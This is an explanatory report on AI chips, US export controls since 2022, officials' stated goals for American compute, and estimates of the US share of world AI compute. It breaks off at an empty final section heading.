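# Can US export controls keep most of the world's AI compute in American hands for decades?

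## AI chips, the supply chain that makes them, and the US export controls

AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips to train and run artificial intelligence models. Companies install these chips by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centres. A few firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan control the supply chain that produces nearly all of the best ones. Since October 2022 the US government has used this concentration to limit how much AI compute China can get, through export controls that require a licence to send listed chips, memory or chipmaking tools to certain places or buyers.

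Supporters of the policy want most of the world's AI compute to be in the United States or belong to American companies, and they want China to have far less of it. They expect one or both to keep America ahead in AI. Each of these three outcomes could happen without the others. If America held 55% of the world's compute and China held 40%, America would have a majority but hardly a secure lead. Or China could stay far behind while America lost its majority to data centres in other countries. These outcomes depend first on who can make the chips and how far American law reaches.

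### What an AI chip consists of

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor specialised for doing many simple calculations at once. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), the central work of an AI model is multiplying matrices and vectors, which are grids and rows of numbers. A graphics processor, or GPU, can spread that work over thousands of small arithmetic units. Nvidia, the American market leader, began by making graphics processors for games. Its H100, released in 2022 at around $34,000, was the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and other chips are still compared with it.

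An AI chip is an assembly built around a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, can expose only a limited area at a time, and Nvidia's dies had grown close to that limit. Since its Blackwell generation of 2024, the company has therefore joined several dies into one processor. Smaller dies also reduce waste, because a flaw in the silicon spoils less of it.

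Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit around the die, where they hold the model's numbers and feed them to the die quickly. An H100 has room for six stacks, though IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* notes that the usual versions ship with five switched on. The later H200 has the same logic die with six stacks of newer memory. The last step is packaging, which mounts dies and memory side by side on a shared base with very dense wiring between them. The leading packaging process is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

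Memory deserves more attention than it usually gets in arguments about chips. A die that calculates faster than its memory can supply numbers spends part of its time idle. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. Memory is also the largest component cost. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that it made up 63% of spending on AI chip components in the last quarter of 2025, with a plausible range of 54% to 73%, compared with 15% for packaging and 13% for logic.

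### Who makes each part

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. The table is based on Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) and American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. It lists companies by home country, though some have factories elsewhere.

| Step | Main companies | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States |
| Fabrication of logic dies; packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
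| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA; Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan |

American companies design most of the world's AI chips but make almost none of them. TSMC manufactures the chips, mainly in Taiwan, though it is investing heavily in factories in Arizona. TSMC needs machines from ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools, which print the finest features. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can achieve nearly the same results by exposing a wafer several times, but this takes more steps and spoils more chips. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, had access to TSMC until US rules cut it off. Its Ascend chips have since come through a separate manufacturing chain, and they made up roughly 6% of AI chips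 in 2025.

Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are scarcer than advanced logic. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Phones and ordinary computers use the rest of the logic. TSMC could in principle move logic capacity from phones to AI, but nobody had spare HBM. That scarcity partly explains why Washington came to target memory separately.

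### Measuring compute in H100-equivalents

AI chips differ so much in power that a plain count of them is nearly useless. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e). In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* the method is to take the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second, divide by the same figure for the H100, and multiply by the number of chips. (An 8-bit operation works on numbers stored in eight binary digits, which is coarse but good enough for much AI work.)

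AMD's MI300X makes a simple example. The specification table in *Hardware Assumptions and Units* gives it about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the H100 about 1,979 trillion:

2,615 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 1.32

A data centre with 100,000 MI300X chips has a capacity of about 132,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Each of Google's newer TPUv7 chips is equivalent to about 2.3 H100e.

Epoch AI describes the unit as an imperfect proxy because it is based on chips' rated specifications. The clearest omission is memory. An H200 counts as exactly 1.0 H100e because it has the same logic die, but its memory delivers 4.8 terabytes a second against the H100's 3.35. A language model has to read its stored parameters from memory repeatedly as it writes an answer, so the H200 will often be noticeably faster at that job. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025), a study of the limits on running language models, treats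 arithmetic speed as one of four constraints, along with memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the delay when chips have to wait for one another. That delay depends on networking, the cables and switches that connect chips into a cluster, which Epoch AI mostly leaves out of its chip counts. The maturity of AMD's programming tools also affects how much of its rated speed an MI300X reaches.

These omissions can substantially change estimates of how fast compute is growing. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) applies this index to chip sales and finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

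An H100e count can mislead in either direction when comparing countries. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth, so the count understates how well a stock of H20s can run models. It overstates the capability of chips with poor memory or immature software. Most of Epoch AI's sales estimates also have a 90% interval that spans about a factor of two, and they count chips that designers have delivered, some of which are not yet running in a data centre. These errors might account for a 20% gap between two countries, but not a tenfold one.

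### Three points of control

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export controls, which cover finished chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the equipment used to make both.

BIS decides which finished chips need an export licence mainly by their "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit width of the numbers it works on. The H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. On 16-bit numbers it runs half as fast, at about 989 trillion, which gives the same TPP, so a designer gains nothing by choosing which number format to quote.

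Since October 2023, a data-centre chip has fallen under the strictest control if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and it has enough performance per square millimetre of die. The density test is meant to stop buyers from getting round the limit with many small but advanced chips. The H100 and H200 are far above both TPP thresholds. IFP, a Washington think tank, writes that they exceed the TPP threshold almost tenfold, which fits the lower threshold of 1,600.

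Chipmakers can design chips that fall just below the thresholds. The first version of the rule, in 2022, also set a threshold for how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which had slower links but the H100's full arithmetic speed. In 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed threshold with one for performance density. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 is spread over a large die, which keeps its density low. This was all legal, but each round took months, and Chinese companies kept buying chips in the meantime.

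If the export threshold stays fixed, the gap between the best chips and the best chip below the threshold widens as the best chips improve, without any new rule. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times, and calculate that a recent policy change would cut it to 3.54 times. These figures fit a comparison of Nvidia's top chip with the H20 and then with the H200. If that reading is right, "uncontrolled" is slightly inaccurate, because the H200 still needs a licence for China.

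The United States began controlling exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) separately in December 2024. A company that can make its own logic dies still needs HBM to build a competitive AI chip, and three firms supply most of it. The control applies to memory stacks sold on their own. Stacks mounted in a processor follow the rules for that processor, so the HBM in every H20 that Nvidia sold to China was exported legally.

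The controls on chipmaking equipment are the oldest of the three. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Dutch government to block the sale of an EUV machine to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Without that pressure, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), SMIC would have had its first machine in 2019 and probably many more since. The October 2022 rules extended the restrictions to other advanced tools, and Japan and the Netherlands soon introduced similar controls. Washington needs their cooperation because US firms account for 41% of the value added in chipmaking equipment and Europe and Japan for 24% each, according to the American Action Forum. If only American firms observed a ban, their foreign competitors would gain much of the business. The same analysis finds that US controls have usually been stricter than those of Europe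 and Asia, and that foreign companies have filled part of the gap.

The three controls work at different speeds. A ban on finished chips affects buyers within months, once they use up their stockpiles. A ban on chipmaking equipment takes years to have an effect, because factories keep using the tools they already own, but it determines how many chips China can later make for itself.

### How US rules reach goods made abroad

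Most AI chips are fabricated in Taiwan and many never pass through the United States, but BIS can still regulate them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS cites the act as the basis for its rules in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The act covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. An H100 that a company in Singapore bought lawfully remains under US rules when the company sells it on.

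Two further rules extend US jurisdiction to foreign-made goods. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign product falls under US jurisdiction once controlled American content passes a set share of its value, commonly 25%. The foreign direct product rule can apply even to a product with no American parts, if the maker used certain American technology or software, or worked in a plant whose essential equipment derives from American technology. Advanced chip factories everywhere use tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, so in practice the rule covers advanced AI chips from almost any of them. TSMC, for example, needs a US licence to ship such a chip from Taiwan to Shanghai. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that BIS has kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips.

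BIS also requires a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips are delivered. This requirement dates from November 2023, and BIS restated it in guidance in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needs a licence to receive an H100. The requirement did not cover renting time on someone else's H100, because renting does not transfer the chip.

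The export controls don't put BIS inspectors in Taiwan or Malaysia. Foreign companies comply largely because they would otherwise lose American tools, software and customers, so the threat weakens if they come to need those things less.

### The main rules since 2022

- October 2022: BIS issued the first controls on AI chips for China, which ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) describes as covering both the chips and the technology to manufacture them.
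- October 2023: BIS rewrote the performance thresholds and, as set out in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, extended the licence requirement to all 22 arms-embargoed countries and Macau, and to companies headquartered there.
- December 2024: BIS added HBM to the controlled items and widened the list of restricted chipmaking tools.
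- January 2025: in its last days the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and gave exporters 120 days from publication to comply, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).
- April 2025 onwards: the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, relented within months and approved limited sales, after which, IFP reports, Chinese regulators banned purchases of the chip.
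- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, often described as a repeal, although most of the text stayed on the books until November 2026.
- December 2025: President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and a rule of January 2026 in the Federal Register set the conditions, among them a laboratory test of every shipment.
- November 2026: BIS began to require a licence for chips bound for data centres anywhere that provide significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, a rule that BIS (2026) presented as closing a way around the limits on physical shipments; the threshold is 12,000,000 TPP, or roughly 760 H100s.

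## Who has said that America should hold most AI compute, and for how long

None of the export controls sets a share of the world's compute that America should hold. The percentages in the January 2025 diffusion rule applied to each approved company's own chips. Officials have described the wider goal in speeches, fact sheets and plans, in quite different terms over the years. In 2022 they wanted the largest possible lead in chips. By January 2025 they also wanted data centres to stay in America, and a few months later a new administration was measuring success by how much of the world uses American technology.

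### The largest possible lead in chips

On 16 September 2022, about three weeks before the first controls on AI chips, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told a technology summit that America "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in "foundational" technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). For these technologies, he rejected what he called the "sliding scale" that American policy had long followed, under which the country needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors.

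The change affects how the government would set a chip threshold. Under a sliding scale, the government raises the threshold as American chips improve, so China can always buy chips that are a few years old. If the government's aim is the largest possible lead, it has little reason to raise the threshold.

Sullivan was talking about how advanced the chips are, though, and a country can be two generations ahead and still have less compute in total. He didn't specify a share of world compute or say where data centres should be. He gave no end date either, although he thought controls could work slowly, citing the restrictions on Russia as evidence that they could "over time degrade" an adversary's battlefield capabilities. The only period he mentioned was "the coming decade", when he expected computing, biotechnology and clean energy to matter more than other technologies.

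### The diffusion rule and compute at home

The diffusion rule made keeping compute in America an aim of the export controls. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says that America should not "offshore this critical technology" and that "the world's AI" should run "on American rails". These aims are in tension, since a data centre full of Nvidia chips in Malaysia runs AI on American technology but puts the compute abroad. The rule tried to reconcile them with numerical limits on compute abroad.

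The AI Diffusion Framework sorted countries into three tiers, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists in full. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Tier 3 was China, Russia and the other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau, and licence applications for these countries faced a presumption of denial. Every other country was in tier 2. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that this put India, Israel and Switzerland in the same tier as Yemen, and left Poland and the Baltic states out of tier 1 despite their NATO membership.

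A company based in tier 1 could install unlimited chips within tier 1. There were several routes for tier 2, which the table gives in H100e. The table combines the fact sheet, figures from CSIS, and the regulatory text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies.

| Route into a tier 2 country | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence | Most buyers | About 1,700 H100e per buyer per year |
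| Ordinary licence | Any exporter | About 50,000 H100e per country through 2027, shared by everyone |
| Ordinary licence, after an agreement between governments | Any exporter | Up to about 100,000 H100e per country |
| National validated end user | Approved companies from outside tier 3 | About 100,000 H100e by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 by the end of 2027 |
| Universal validated end user | Approved companies from tier 1 | Percentages of the company's own compute |

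The country cap was a total for the whole period, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until after 2027 for more. BIS set the cap at 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H100s. Newer chips are more powerful, so the same cap would cover fewer of them. CSIS calculates that it would cover about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s, or 13,000 of the later GB300s. Because the cap was fixed, it would have been a shrinking share of the world's fast-growing compute.

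The universal status was meant mainly for large cloud companies such as Microsoft, and it contained the limits that come closest to an official target for the American share. In the regulation, BIS set three of them:

- no more than 25% of the company's AI compute outside the United States and the 18 allies;
- no more than 7% in any single country outside that group;
- for companies with headquarters in the United States, no more than 50% outside the United States.

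BIS added up the TPP of the controlled data-centre chips owned by a company, its parents and its subsidiaries. Chips below the export threshold, such as the H20 at that time, did not count. Companies had to report their holdings every February and August.

Suppose an American cloud company owned chips equivalent to 1 million H100s. It would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have put up to 250,000 in tier 2, with no more than 70,000 in any one tier 2 country. Using the full allowance would have taken at least four tier 2 countries. Without special permission, the company could not have trained a model in tier 2 above the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but it could still have run finished models there for local customers. The fact sheet described the purpose as "keeping frontier training at home".

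A 50% floor sounds like a guarantee that America would hold most of the world's compute, but it was nothing of the kind. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, explained on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded when the rule came out, that the limits applied to each company and not to the world total. If American companies with universal status owned 70% of the world's compute and each kept exactly half at home, they would account for:

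0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35

That is 35% of world compute in the United States, plus whatever other companies built there. Even if those companies owned every AI chip on Earth, the floor would require only half of them to be in the United States. The floor also applied only to companies that wanted universal status. An American company that built only in tier 1 didn't need the status, and could apparently have put all its chips in Norway.

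The limits make more sense as a way to slow future movement of compute abroad. Heim assumed that officials knew, when they set the limits, that America already had more than half of AI compute and tier 1 more than three quarters. He described the goal as maintaining that structure. On the same podcast, Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, compared data centres with chip factories. America's share of semiconductor manufacturing had dropped from nearly 40% in 1990 to less than 20% while Asian governments paid companies to build in their countries. Goodrich feared waking up in ten years to find American AI "in a desert, controlled by nations friendly with Russia and China".

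No company ever had to meet the floor, because BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, just before the compliance deadline. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that BIS also promised a replacement, and Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing* describes the months of vague signals that followed.

On 31 July 2025 Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the secretaries of commerce and state about the promised replacement for the AI diffusion rule. Warren and Rounds (2025) asked for provisions that would encourage each company to have more than half of the computers on which it trains its most advanced models on American soil. This is probably the clearest request for a domestic majority by any elected official, but it covers only each company's training compute and leaves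 out the chips that serve users. Elsewhere in the letter, the senators say they want "the center of gravity for AI infrastructure" to remain in the United States.

### From compute at home to market share

In a speech on 10 June 2025, David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, said that America would have won the AI race if in five years "American technology is, say, 80 percent of global compute". He also said that America needed "the most compute" and ideally "a large compute differential" over China, which he saw as a matter of building permits and electricity. He criticised the diffusion rule, arguing that technology companies win by spreading their products. MeriTalk reported the speech in *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*.

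Sacks's 80% target is unusually precise for this debate, but it counts compute that uses American technology, even if that compute is abroad and foreign-owned. If a Saudi company fills its own data centre in Riyadh with Nvidia chips, the whole site counts towards the 80%. Measured by who designed the chips, America had probably met the target before Sacks set it, given Huawei's share of only about 6%.

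The administration's main statement of its aims is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July 2025. President Trump's foreword calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The second of the plan's three parts calls for faster permits, a larger electricity grid and more chip factories at home. These measures would presumably increase the amount of compute in America, but the White House did not specify what share of the world's compute America should hold. The third part covers policy abroad. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the government proposes to export the "full AI technology stack", meaning hardware, models, software, applications and standards, to any country that joins "America's AI alliance". It calls failing to meet foreign demand an "unforced error" that would send those countries to America's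 rivals. The plan keeps the older approach to adversaries, which is to deny them advanced compute, check the location of exported chips, and control more of the parts that go into chipmaking tools.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, read Trump's AI Action Plan as a move away from restricting compute and towards promoting American technology abroad. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) was more critical, arguing that the plan defines the rest of the world as a market that America must fully supply before China does.

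On the same day, Trump signed an executive order to create the American AI Exports Program. The order's policy, as quoted in NAM's *President Trump Seeks to Export "American AI Technology Stack"*, is to "preserve and extend American leadership in AI" and to reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries' systems. Applications did not open until April 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) invited groups of companies to propose complete packages for foreign buyers by the end of June. The department's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026) reported 78 applications in July. William Kimmitt, the under secretary in charge, said in the U.S. Department of Commerce announcement that the next generation of global AI infrastructure should be "built on American technology,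 standards, and values". This goal concerns who supplies the infrastructure, so the program could succeed completely even if the share of compute inside the United States fell.

The US still controls chip exports while promoting AI sales abroad. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes two tracks, a tiered review of advanced chip exports and government-backed sales of American AI packages. When White House officials talk about winning, they tend to mean the sales. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said in September 2025 that "the metric is market share", as reported in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He suggested counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. This would measure how much people use American systems, but it would be very hard to do for Chinese ones. The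 goal in America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* is for American companies to capture "the majority of global market share across the AI stack", which is also a share of sales.

### Four different aims

Leaving market share aside, these statements contain four aims for compute itself.

The first is a majority of AI compute located in the United States. Warren and Rounds wanted this, and the 50% floor encouraged it. American courts, regulators and security agencies have the most direct control over machines on American soil.

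The second possible goal is for American companies to own most AI compute, wherever the machines are. Hardly anyone states this as a separate goal, but people implicitly use this measure when they count an American cloud company's data centres in Europe or the Gulf as part of the American lead.

Others would be content with a majority of AI compute held by the United States and its allies, which the 25% limit was supposed to protect. In the CNAS report *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) recommends keeping the frontier of AI training in "the United States and its closest allies" and supplying less powerful compute to other partners. Egan supports large data centres in the Gulf as long as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia do not overtake the United States.

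The last aim, a wide lead over China, has the longest history and the broadest support. Officials from Sullivan to Sacks have backed it, and so have companies. In a comment on the diffusion rule, the AI developer Anthropic called American dominance in AI "contingent on America's continued compute advantage". None of these statements includes a number for how wide the lead should be.

Three hypothetical distributions of the world's compute show how easily one of these aims could be met while another is missed. In the first, American companies build many data centres in the Gulf. In the second, China catches up. In the third, governments outside the alliance buy chips for their own data centres.

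| Share of world compute | Gulf build-out | Chinese catch-up | Other governments build |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the United States | 40% | 52% | 42% |
| In the 18 allies | 15% | 8% | 6% |
| In China | 10% | 35% | 10% |
| In other countries | 35% | 5% | 42% |
| Owned by American companies, anywhere | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| US compute ÷ Chinese compute, by location | 4.0 | 1.5 | 4.2 |

With the Gulf build-out, America loses its majority at home but meets the other three aims. When China catches up, America keeps all three majorities, but its lead over China nearly disappears. In the third case, America loses every majority but still has more than four times as much compute as China. That case would alarm Warren and Rounds, but Sacks might well call it a victory, provided the other governments had bought American chips.

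An American majority limits China's compute, but only weakly. If America has a share *s* of the world's AI compute, China can have at most 1 − *s*, so America has at least *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) times as much as China. A 51% share guarantees a ratio of only 1.04, and an 80% share guarantees a ratio of four. America would need about 91% to guarantee a tenfold gap through its share alone. In practice, other countries would hold much of the rest, so America could have a large lead over China with a much smaller share. The gap depends on how much compute China has, so controls aimed at China can serve the fourth aim without doing much for the first.

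### Where the "decades" come from

No official text seems to say that America should hold most of the world's AI compute for decades. The White House's executive order on AI exports, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, uses the phrase "for decades to come" in its first paragraph, but to describe how long AI "will define the future of economic growth, national security, and global competitiveness". The order also calls for "continued technological dominance" without saying for how long.

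The word "decades" appeared earlier outside government. In December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that balancing the competing interests in AI exports would occupy US policymakers "for years and probably decades to come". This may be where the word entered the argument over chip exports, but Carnegie was predicting how long the policy problem would last, not proposing that America keep a majority for that long. The idea of a decades-long majority has no clear first author and looks more like an inference from open-ended words. The summary on the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page refers to "an enduring global alliance", and Egan wants to turn a short-term lead into "an enduring advantage". A reader who takes "enduring" seriously and believes that AI will shape the world for decades can easily conclude that the lead has to last as long.

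The dates officials did give were much closer. The diffusion rule's country caps ran to the end of 2027, though its percentage limits had no expiry date, and Sacks set his 80% test for 2030. Supporters of the controls don't treat the lead as secure even for that long. Egan warns that it "may be short-lived", and David Feith testified to the Senate in June 2026 that the compute advantage "will last only if U.S. and allied policy preserves it".

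Which policy is reasonable also depends on the intended time horizon, as CSIS argues about the diffusion rule. If officials expected artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) within two or three years, they might accept angering the countries in tier 2. But the same caps could defeat their purpose if they wanted long-term control over the world's AI technology, because those countries would have time and a reason to build or buy alternatives.

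## What counts as American compute, and how large the share is now

To judge whether most AI compute is American, we need a rule for which chips count as American. Every chip in use has a location, an owner, a user and at least one government with legal authority over it. For most of the world's AI chips, these all belong to the same country. The hard cases are data centres that American companies build abroad, foreign data centres that American companies rent, and chips that Chinese companies rent.

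### Four ways to assign a chip to a country

Counted by location, a chip is American if it is in the United States. Location is fairly easy to observe, because chips cross borders and data centres are hard to hide. It also determines which government can cut the power or send in the police.

A chip counts as American by ownership if it belongs to a company headquartered in the United States. Ownership can be unclear, though. Developers and outside investors jointly own some of the data centres that people think of as belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the same will be true of Hyperion, a large site that Meta is building. Epoch AI therefore assigns chips to owners informally, without strict legal criteria.

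A chip is American by use if an American organisation trains or runs its models on it. This is probably the closest of the four definitions to what people mean by a race in AI, since a rented chip trains a model just as well as an owned one. It's also the hardest to measure, because rental contracts are private and a cloud company can give a chip to a new customer within hours.

It can also be unclear whether use is American when the model is Chinese. Many American data centres run Chinese models whose developers have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone can copy them. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that America's lead in chips and cloud services gives these models a platform to spread. If an American cloud company runs a Chinese model for a customer in Ohio, this would usually count as American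 use, because analysts usually go by the organisation that controls the work. Somebody worried about the spread of Chinese models would count it differently.

US legal reach over chips depends on where they are and who owns them. It is greatest over chips on American soil, where US courts and agencies can act directly. When an American company's chips are abroad, the US government can give orders to the company but not to the host government. It has a weaker hold on foreign-owned chips that fall under US export rules, where its power lies in attaching conditions to the licence and refusing to license the next shipment.

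### Three data centres that divide the definitions

| Case | Location | Ownership | Use | US legal reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia | Malaysia | American | Depends on the customer | Strong, but shared with Malaysia |
| A Gulf-owned campus rented to an American AI developer | Gulf | Gulf | American | Through chip licences and the tenant |
| A Chinese company renting chips in the United States | American | American | Chinese | Strongest |

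The Malaysian data centre is American by ownership, and Washington can tell its owner whom to serve, though until recently it seldom did. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia that they accessed remotely. BIS had the authority to prevent this through conditions on chip exports but had not historically used it when Carnegie wrote, before the licence rule of November 2026. A data centre like this one could therefore count towards an American majority by ownership even if a Chinese company used every chip in it.

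The Gulf campus is the reverse. An American developer uses all the compute there, but someone else owns the chips and the land. If the owner or its government fell out with Washington, the developer could lose the site when the lease ended, or sooner. Washington could respond by withholding new chips and technical support, which would do more harm as the installed chips aged. Each side therefore has some leverage over the other, and counting compute only by who uses it would miss the Gulf state's leverage.

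When Chinese companies rent compute inside the United States, they raise the American share by both location and ownership whenever a cloud company adds chips to meet the demand. Carnegie thinks this probably happens but says little is known about it. Chinese companies most likely prefer to rent in other countries, because Washington has more power to collect intelligence within its own borders. That preference suggests that having the chips in the United States has some value even when the user is Chinese. American agencies can at least watch the machines, and they could cut the customer off if the law allowed it.

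Location is the most relevant measure if the main fear is that a foreign government will seize American data centres. For limiting what China can train, use matters most, followed by legal reach. Ownership is a reasonable proxy for control as long as American companies obey the US government and host governments don't interfere with them. Quarterly company accounts also provide more evidence on ownership than on the other measures, which may be why it is used so often.

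### The share by location

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, gives the best current estimate, which is based on customs records. It estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including the chips China makes itself), and about 18% in all other countries combined.

The method works because chipmakers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, and customs officials record where the chips go when they leave the island. Epoch AI combines customs records from around the world with estimates of Chinese production, which never crosses a border.

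Customs records also have weaknesses. A chip may go to one country for assembly into a server and to another for use, so an analyst has to trace it through several sets of records that may not agree. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Using China's figures would therefore produce a higher estimate of its compute than using Malaysia's. The records also show when chips arrive, which can be months before anyone switches them on, and they don't identify who owns or rents them.

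A Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), gives two more figures from the same analysis. The United States reportedly accounted for 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, which would mean its share was still rising. China reportedly had about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but 10% of the compute. Both figures are plausible compared with Epoch AI's own summary, but they are secondhand, and the report wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington.

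Older estimates by location come from lists of known machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave the United States about 75% and China 15% of the total performance in a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers. The dataset covered perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's total in early 2025, but people still quote the 75% and 15% figures as shares of world compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters were on American soil in May 2025, a figure that may well rest on the same data.

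Coverage of China was especially poor. In its own charts of these clusters, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure. China's true share may still have been 15% or less, because the list also left out most American compute. If it missed a larger fraction of American compute than of Chinese compute, it would have overstated China's share even though it understated China's total.

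A newer list of very large sites has the same limits. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Epoch AI had identified just over 60 such sites, running or under construction, three of them in China. All the sites together amount to about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. One of the Chinese sites, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The list is good evidence of who is building giant campuses, but if China spreads its chips over many medium-sized sites, it will understate China's compute.

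### The share by ownership

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) divides estimates of total chip sales among buyers. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

The 71% by ownership and the 72% by location cover only partly the same compute, so one does not confirm the other. The ownership figure includes those companies' data centres in Ireland and Malaysia but leaves out every other American owner. xAI had about 3% of the world's compute at the time, so American companies owned at least 74%. Counting the cloud company CoreWeave and many smaller owners would raise that further. Epoch AI lists a sizeable minority of the world's chips under "other" owners, some American and some not, so the American share by ownership could well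 be above 80%.

Epoch AI divides the chips using company accounts, statements to investors, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. It runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities and reports the median result. The sales data mostly record chips when their designer books the revenue, often on delivery to a server assembler, so the figures run weeks or months ahead of the number of chips actually installed.

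Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* explains that the dataset's total for China includes only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China bought. It leaves out smuggled chips and credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. Epoch AI judged that China would need millions of chips to close much of the gap with the American cloud companies, and that smuggling was unlikely to supply that many. This is a fair defence of the overall picture, but leaving out smuggled chips matters a good deal for China's own total.

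### The share by use and by legal reach

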